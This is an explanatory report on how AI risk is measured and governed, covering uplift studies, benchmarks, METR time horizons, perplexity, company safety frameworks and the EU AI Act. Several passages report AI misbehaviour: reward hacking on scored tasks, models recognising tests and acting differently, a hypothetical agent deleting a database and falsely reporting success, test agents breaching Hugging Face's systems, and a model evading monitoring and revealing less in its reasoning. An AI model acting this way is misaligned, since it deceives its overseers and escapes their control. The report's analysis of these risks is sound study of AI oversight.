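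Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how many people in each group succeed. The trial in which British adults asked chatbots about symptoms used the same design for a harmless purpose. Uplift studies come closest to measuring risk because they include the person, who may misunderstand the model or give up. But they are slow, and researchers have to replace the most dangerous tasks with safe exercises.

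Small uplift studies leave a lot of uncertainty about how much a model helps people. In a hypothetical study with 40 people in each group, 12 succeed with the model and 8 without it. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 29 points higher. The developer could truthfully report that it found no significant effect, even though the study was too small to rule out a large one.

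### What a measurement needs before a standard can use it

A kettle standard can limit the temperature of the handle because that measurement has four useful properties. A thermometer measures only temperature, different laboratories get the same reading, and the reading predicts burns. The maker also can't improve the reading without making the handle cooler, which is the purpose of the standard.

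In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. In 170 of them (81%), the designers decided in advance which risk to look for and which prompts should reveal it. Another 33 searched for new ways to trigger a risk that researchers already understood. Five tested for problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen.

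Testing for known dangers is reasonable, and car makers' crash tests do the same. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks included an explicit statement of what they did not cover, so a reader could easily mistake a good score for evidence of general safety.

In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. A rude remark and instructions for making a weapon could each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks rate failures by severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with something firmer than the designers' own judgement, such as an industry standard. The objectives in aviation's DO-178C are also pass-or-fail, but more of them apply when a failure would do more damage.

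Yu and colleagues also object when researchers call a failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, since the rate depends on which prompts the designers chose. They suggest adjusting it for how often real users make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

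| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests answered, per million of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column applies the formula to the published inputs. Yu and colleagues print about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from their formula. With the corrected figures, the model answers about 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests, although its refusal rates for the two differ by only 13 percentage points.

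The adjustment brings the score closer to what happens in use, but the score still counts answers rather than measuring harm. One answer that encourages a suicidal person could be worse than thousands of explicit stories. To combine the rows into a single figure, someone would have to decide how many explicit stories are as harmful as one such answer. The formula also relies on users wording their requests much like those in the benchmark, and a determined attacker won't do that.

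Even a precise score may measure the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does. They cite two recent analyses of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it is named after. According to these analyses, benchmarks often don't establish a clear connection between a word such as "safety" and what their scores measure.

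### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of ability built much more carefully than most benchmarks. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model often finishes several times faster than the expert, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone.

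METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it relies on experts' guesses of how long they take. Testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable tools for it and fix faults unrelated to its ability. The model then attempts each task in a larger, separate set six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all.

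METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR (2026) rearranges the formula to give the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time at three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about seven minutes. A hospital or a bank might care more about the seven-minute figure than the 12-hour one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

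The curve also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task groups, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, then refitting the curve to each sample. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the new model might have been barely better or more than ten times better. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

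In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November with many longer tasks. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), METR now estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the horizon would rise from 16 hours to 160 in a year. METR would then have to pay people to spend four working weeks on each of many tasks.

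The measure is fairly repeatable. When METR (2026) changed its testing software and revised its tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures were generally within the old margins of error. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to pass by cheating. In March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. METR publishes its analysis code and data but keeps some of its tasks private, which stops developers from training models on them but makes it harder for another laboratory to repeat the whole test. Anyone setting a standard for AI would face the same choice about whether to publish the tests, whereas kettle makers can know exactly how the laboratory will test their handles.

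It is less clear how well the horizon predicts success at real work. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks parts of it. Scoring also makes a large difference on SWE-CoWork, another benchmark, where the best coding agents passed nearly two-thirds of the individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks, according to KIberblick. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

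Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. The horizons he extrapolated for an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived them from scores on other tests, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements.

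### Why a longer horizon doesn't mean a particular level of risk

Suppose two models both have a time horizon of 12 hours. When they can't finish a task, one stops and explains the problem, while the other deletes the customer's database and reports success. Both outcomes count equally as failures, so the score doesn't reflect the difference. The time horizon also doesn't measure whether a model refuses criminal requests, what safeguards surround the model or who has access to it.

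METR looks for one kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to pass without doing the work. Reviewers check suspicious attempts and may rescore them, which makes the horizon a better measure of ability. But losing credit for cheating lowers a model's horizon just as being unable to do the task does, and a regulator would want to know which had happened.

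Ability is still relevant to risk, because a model that can't break into a network can't help anyone else do it either, so AI companies base many of their safety thresholds on capability evaluations. But high ability is much weaker evidence of high risk. A model that can complete longer tasks could cause more damage, but it could also make fewer mistakes or find more of a company's security flaws before criminals do.

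### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that requires no test tasks, and use it to inform shared safety standards, including limits on development.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen before, and a lower score is better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 0.69 in this example.

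OpenAI measured its models' loss on its internal source code. KIberblick reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved a series of open mathematical problems. This corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki argues that models soon get top marks on tests of particular tasks, whereas perplexity has remained a useful measure for years and falling values have reliably preceded new abilities. He expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

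The main weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt problems and reward the successful attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the company's evidence, using AECI, an index of overall ability on which higher is better.

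| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but only third in ability. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Models whose weights anyone can download show a similar pattern. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ability among models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%.

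Comparing companies is also difficult because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 400. If one company splits the page into 500 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing losses per token without adjustment would make Anthropic's models look more advanced. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to correct, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Companies would also have to agree on which text to use for the comparison. OpenAI is unlikely to give its source code to competitors, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points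 out that the company admits to having only a small amount of suitable text.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. A model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident about tokens it already predicts correctly, which doesn't improve its accuracy.

Perplexity is more precise than a time horizon and doesn't require weeks of human work, but it is even less directly related to harm. A time horizon is measured on tasks that somebody might want done, while a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 shows only that a model has become better at predicting text. Someone would still have to find out what else the model could do.

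### Why a reassuring score can be wrong

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't bring out its full abilities, which researchers call weak elicitation. The model may need a web browser, more time or clearer instructions. METR's practice tasks are meant to catch such problems, but testers can never be sure they have tried everything, and someone may discover a better method after the model's release. A developer normally works hard to get high scores, but it would have a reason not to try so hard if a high score on a hacking test meant expensive safeguards or a delayed release. A limit on perplexity would create the same incentive, since a developer could make its model slightly worse at predicting the particular text in the test.

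Tests also become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from one another, which is already happening with tests of hacking. Estimates of time horizons become imprecise for the same reason, since tasks that a model always solves give little information about where it starts to fail. Perplexity may have a similar problem, because no text is perfectly predictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Near that limit, a tiny improvement in loss could accompany a large gain in ability.

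Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. In a similar case in the car industry, US regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

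A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some evaluations more than others. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was fake. But if a model refuses to misbehave in a test, testers can't tell whether it would also refuse when the consequences were real. Running the same test on more prompts doesn't help, because the error would be the same every time. Testers can make their tests more realistic or compare the results with records of real use. Pachocki expects models to become even better at recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is likely to become weaker evidence.

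### The international network's guidance

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have begun to agree on how to run these tests. Their group was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, which is for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it in four points:

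- Evaluators should define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that fit.
- They should make results comparable by paying attention to the model's settings and the scoring criteria.
- They should keep improving how they elicit the relevant abilities.
- They should keep proper logs and check for common technical faults.

If evaluators follow this advice, two laboratories are more likely to get the same result, and fewer dangerous abilities will go unnoticed because of badly configured tests. Repeatability matters because the other requirements depend on it. But the four points cover how to conduct an evaluation, not what score a model must reach or what level of risk is too high.

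Members of the network also published separate papers on questions that remain open. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete system instead of only the model inside it, which would require realistic surroundings and data that represent actual users. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or allow developers to train on the test. When time and money are short, France's institute recommends starting with the decision the test is meant to inform and asking which results would change it. The network plans to focus next on AI agents, which are harder to test than a chatbot that answers one question at a time because they can take many steps on their own.

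## Company safety frameworks: thresholds based on capability

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to give a model stronger protections. A threshold is somewhat like an acceptance criterion, except that it limits what a model may be able to do without these protections instead of how much harm is tolerable.

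### From a feared harm to a required safeguard

To set a threshold, a company picks a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and identifies what prevents it today. One barrier is that few people have the necessary expertise, so the company sets the threshold at a model's ability to provide enough of that expertise to someone who lacks it. Testers look for this ability with exam questions, practice tasks and uplift studies. If the model has it, the framework requires safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help. It also requires the company to protect the model's weights, because someone who stole them could remove those safeguards.

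OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of harm, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, when someone could steal it or it could cause harm by itself. If the safeguards aren't ready, OpenAI has to withhold the model.

Thresholds based on capability let a laboratory avoid the hardest part of a risk estimate, which is predicting how many people would attempt an attack. The laboratory can't look that number up, but it can test whether a model gives correct advice about a biology task.

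### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises the original commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, says one aim was to make companies work on safeguards more urgently, because they could not train a more capable model until they had finished its protections.

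OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies could define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and had to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. In its progress report for Paris, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the framework it had published before Seoul.

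By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed policies from 12 of the 20 companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for stopping a release, and eight stated conditions for stopping development. Most companies that published a policy had therefore adopted the same mechanism, but each had set its own thresholds and conditions.

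### Biological thresholds compared

The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it | Not stated |
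| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Develop a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | A world with only the AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known threat | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out all the work on a known or new one | Not stated |
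| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

Whether a model crosses a threshold could depend on the baseline in the last column. Suppose a new chatbot helps a novice much more than the tools of 2021 did, but no more than other chatbots already on sale. It could reach High under OpenAI's definition, but a company that compared it with competing chatbots would find no additional help.

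Companies even define "novice" differently. OpenAI includes anyone with a basic technical background, while Microsoft's framework calls someone with a science education "medium-skilled". Google DeepMind's definition of its capability thresholds comes closest to a limit on risk because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* reports that version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework defines Tracked Capability Levels as well as critical ones.

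Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a joint framework in July 2025. It sets two lines for each risk. Developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict access when a model crosses the yellow line, an early warning, and suspend development or deployment when it crosses the red line. Assessors consider a model's abilities, the setting in which people use it and the source of the threat, so the framework covers more of what determines risk than a threshold based on capability alone. In its first tests, the laboratory found no model past a red line, but could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risk.

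### Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3

Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was an earlier version of the first row in the table that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had reached this threshold, but concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, although it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold.

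Part of the evidence came from an uplift study, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, the technical report it published with the release. Small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The increase with Opus 4 was therefore

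63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5 times

Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold increase would mean significant additional risk, and that an increase below 2.8 times would mean minimal risk. The increase with Opus 4 was just under 2.8 times, but each group's average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the true increase could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times. Results on Anthropic's other biology tests were mixed. The study also covered only planning, and someone with a good plan could still fail in the laboratory.

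The burden of proof settled the matter. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. The imprecision of a small uplift study counted against the company because it had to show that the effect was small. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model had reached that level.

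The most important safeguards against misuse were classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic had tested such classifiers on an earlier model with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. They reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the share of users' ordinary requests that were refused by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers and exempted some trusted users from them.

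To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The limit works because a model's weights are so large. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte of weights and might be noticed in that time.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also changed its policy, in version 2.2, so that these controls no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders or by employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That is plausible, but the company still lowered its own requirement just before having to meet it.

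Anthropic had its safeguards ready, so the decision didn't delay the model. The decision is good evidence that a threshold can lead a company to add real protections while the danger is still uncertain. It provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model for months if the safeguards hadn't worked.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer makes that promise unconditionally (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list unilaterally, because if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the one that paused would lose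 its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

For known biological weapons, little has changed in practice, since Anthropic says it will keep or improve the ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons, there is a wider gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the industry should do. It thinks the industry should be able to stop even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security that can resist most hacking by leading states. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. The new policy therefore shows that the company promises less than it considers necessary, which the old policy would not have revealed.

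In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay developing or deploying models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their level of safety. The promise doesn't cover a situation where one competitor is careful and another isn't, although Anthropic says it might pause then too.

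In return, the company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a regular report on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own account. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

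### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold a few months later. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. The incident exposed a weakness in frameworks that require safeguards once tests have found a dangerous ability, because the damage happened during the test.

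On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a different model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra would meet that threshold if it could do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks for them
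- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also introduced automated monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework and would "evolve" the document.

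Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, still appears to be in force. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but it was an article, not a new framework.

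It is less clear who applies the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The pauses show that a threshold can slow a company down, although the Hugging Face incident probably contributed as much to them as Astra's test results did. They also show how much depends on what happens after a model crosses the threshold, which the framework describes least precisely.

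### Capability is only part of the risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit risk itself. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled because these refer directly to what people want to avoid.

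Two models can cross the same capability threshold but pose different risks. Suppose both can help a novice equally well with a dangerous task. One runs on its developer's servers, where filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. Anyone can download the other, which has no filters. If the same number of people try to misuse each model, making one request each, the second will help 100 times as many of them.

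Frameworks are supposed to deal with this by requiring safeguards, but they must then specify how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the framework did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and so wasn't much of a commitment.

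Astra illustrates the problem. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to get past its safety training, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and can ban suspicious users, so the true figure could be far lower. On the other hand, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers instruct it to, and reveals less in its written reasoning than its predecessor did. OpenAI may have been right that the remaining risk was small enough. But its framework contains no figure against which anyone else could check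 that judgement.

### How small increases add up

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or earlier models. Measuring it is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, but the comparison becomes a problem when the baseline changes.

Suppose each new model may add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available. After ten releases, the total could be

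1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times

the original risk, even though every release met the rule. The releases could come from different companies, each comparing its model with the others' latest. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's 2021 tools prevents this, but becomes harder to test against every year. Researchers would have to find participants who know nothing they learned from a chatbot, and give them a search engine without AI answers.

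Both companies' frameworks leave room for arguments based on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to state the absolute risk as well as the marginal risk, the part Anthropic itself adds, even when that part is small. A decision to continue that depends heavily on marginal risk needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. These rules make it harder to rely on such arguments without others knowing, but they don't limit the total risk.

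### Who can move a threshold

An AI company can change its own safety thresholds, whereas a kettle maker can't raise the permitted handle temperature when a new model runs hot. Both companies have changed their thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade people as a separate risk. Its recent models had already reached "medium" on the scale for that risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

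Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't justify those safeguards, and began to treat it as a reason for more testing. In July 2026 the company clarified its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. If progress would have halved without AI's help but AI keeps it steady, research is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which steady progress doesn't indicate.

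This reasoning is coherent, and thresholds written in 2023 were bound to contain mistakes. But a company may publish much the same explanation whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding an expensive safeguard. Anthropic keeps a public record of its changes, so outsiders can at least compare versions. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain material changes, but the law lets them define the thresholds.

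### The case for keeping capability thresholds

Developers reply that nobody can yet estimate risk well enough to replace these thresholds. In its framework, as quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as a flexible choice while understanding of the risks is still developing. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become too dangerous. The ransomware estimate supports the developers' position, because its range was too wide for enforcing a limit on expected harm, whereas testers can agree on whether a model broke into a practice network.

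Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. If risk estimates improve, companies could base decisions more directly on the risk limit.

The developers' reply therefore justifies testing for capability, but not skipping the first step. A company can state what chance of a catastrophe it would accept without having a precise estimate of the risk, just as US nuclear regulators set safety goals when calculations of reactor risk were still very uncertain. Such a statement would give outsiders a reason to call a threshold too high or a safeguard too weak. Companies may hesitate because any figure above zero would look bad and could be used against them in court. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately better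 placed to set the figure, since the public bears much of the risk.

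## The EU AI Act: standards by use and rules by capability

AI companies in the European Union are no longer accountable only to themselves for the safety thresholds they choose. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026, has one set of rules for AI systems intended for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. By late October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had finished one standard for the sensitive uses, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

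| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | The intended use | Capability, usually inferred from the computing power used in training |
| Who has to comply | Mainly the maker of the finished system | The model's developer |
| Where the detail comes from | Harmonised standards, most of them unfinished | A voluntary Code of Practice |
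| Who checks before release | Usually the maker, in some cases an independent body | The developer, with some outside evaluators |
| When the rules apply | December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

The high-risk rules follow a method that the EU has used for products since 1985. According to the European Commission, the law contains only "essential requirements", and private standards organisations work out the technical details. For example, the law requires that toys for small children have no parts they could choke on. The toy standard specifies a test cylinder 31.7 mm wide, and any loose part that fits inside it fails.

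The Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who have to show that the product breaks the law. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they have to interpret the law themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*.

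The AI Act's requirements are at least as general as those for toys. The maker of a high-risk system will have to ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" and that the system achieves an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The standards would have to supply specific tests, comparable to the 31.7 mm cylinder used to check toys for small parts.

### Which systems are high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the field they are intended for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the examples of biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, and that product needs an independent check.

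As in medical device law, the maker's stated purpose matters a lot. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that an AI system has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that a manufacturer adds only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function.

The Act addresses one gap that medical device law leaves open. An employer that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become legally responsible for the system as though it were the developer. Someone then has a duty to assess the risk, but the employer knows far less about the model than the actual developer does.

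### One finished standard

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards by April 2025. The request now covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that they missed the April deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

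When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together. The committee also couldn't reuse ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, for quality management, because the Commission had concluded that the standard's concept of risk differs fundamentally from the Act's.

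The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It calls for tests that others can reproduce and requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. The requirements should concern the product's properties, not the company's competence or resources. A standard for accuracy or robustness that met all these criteria would fill much of the gap in AI safety standards.

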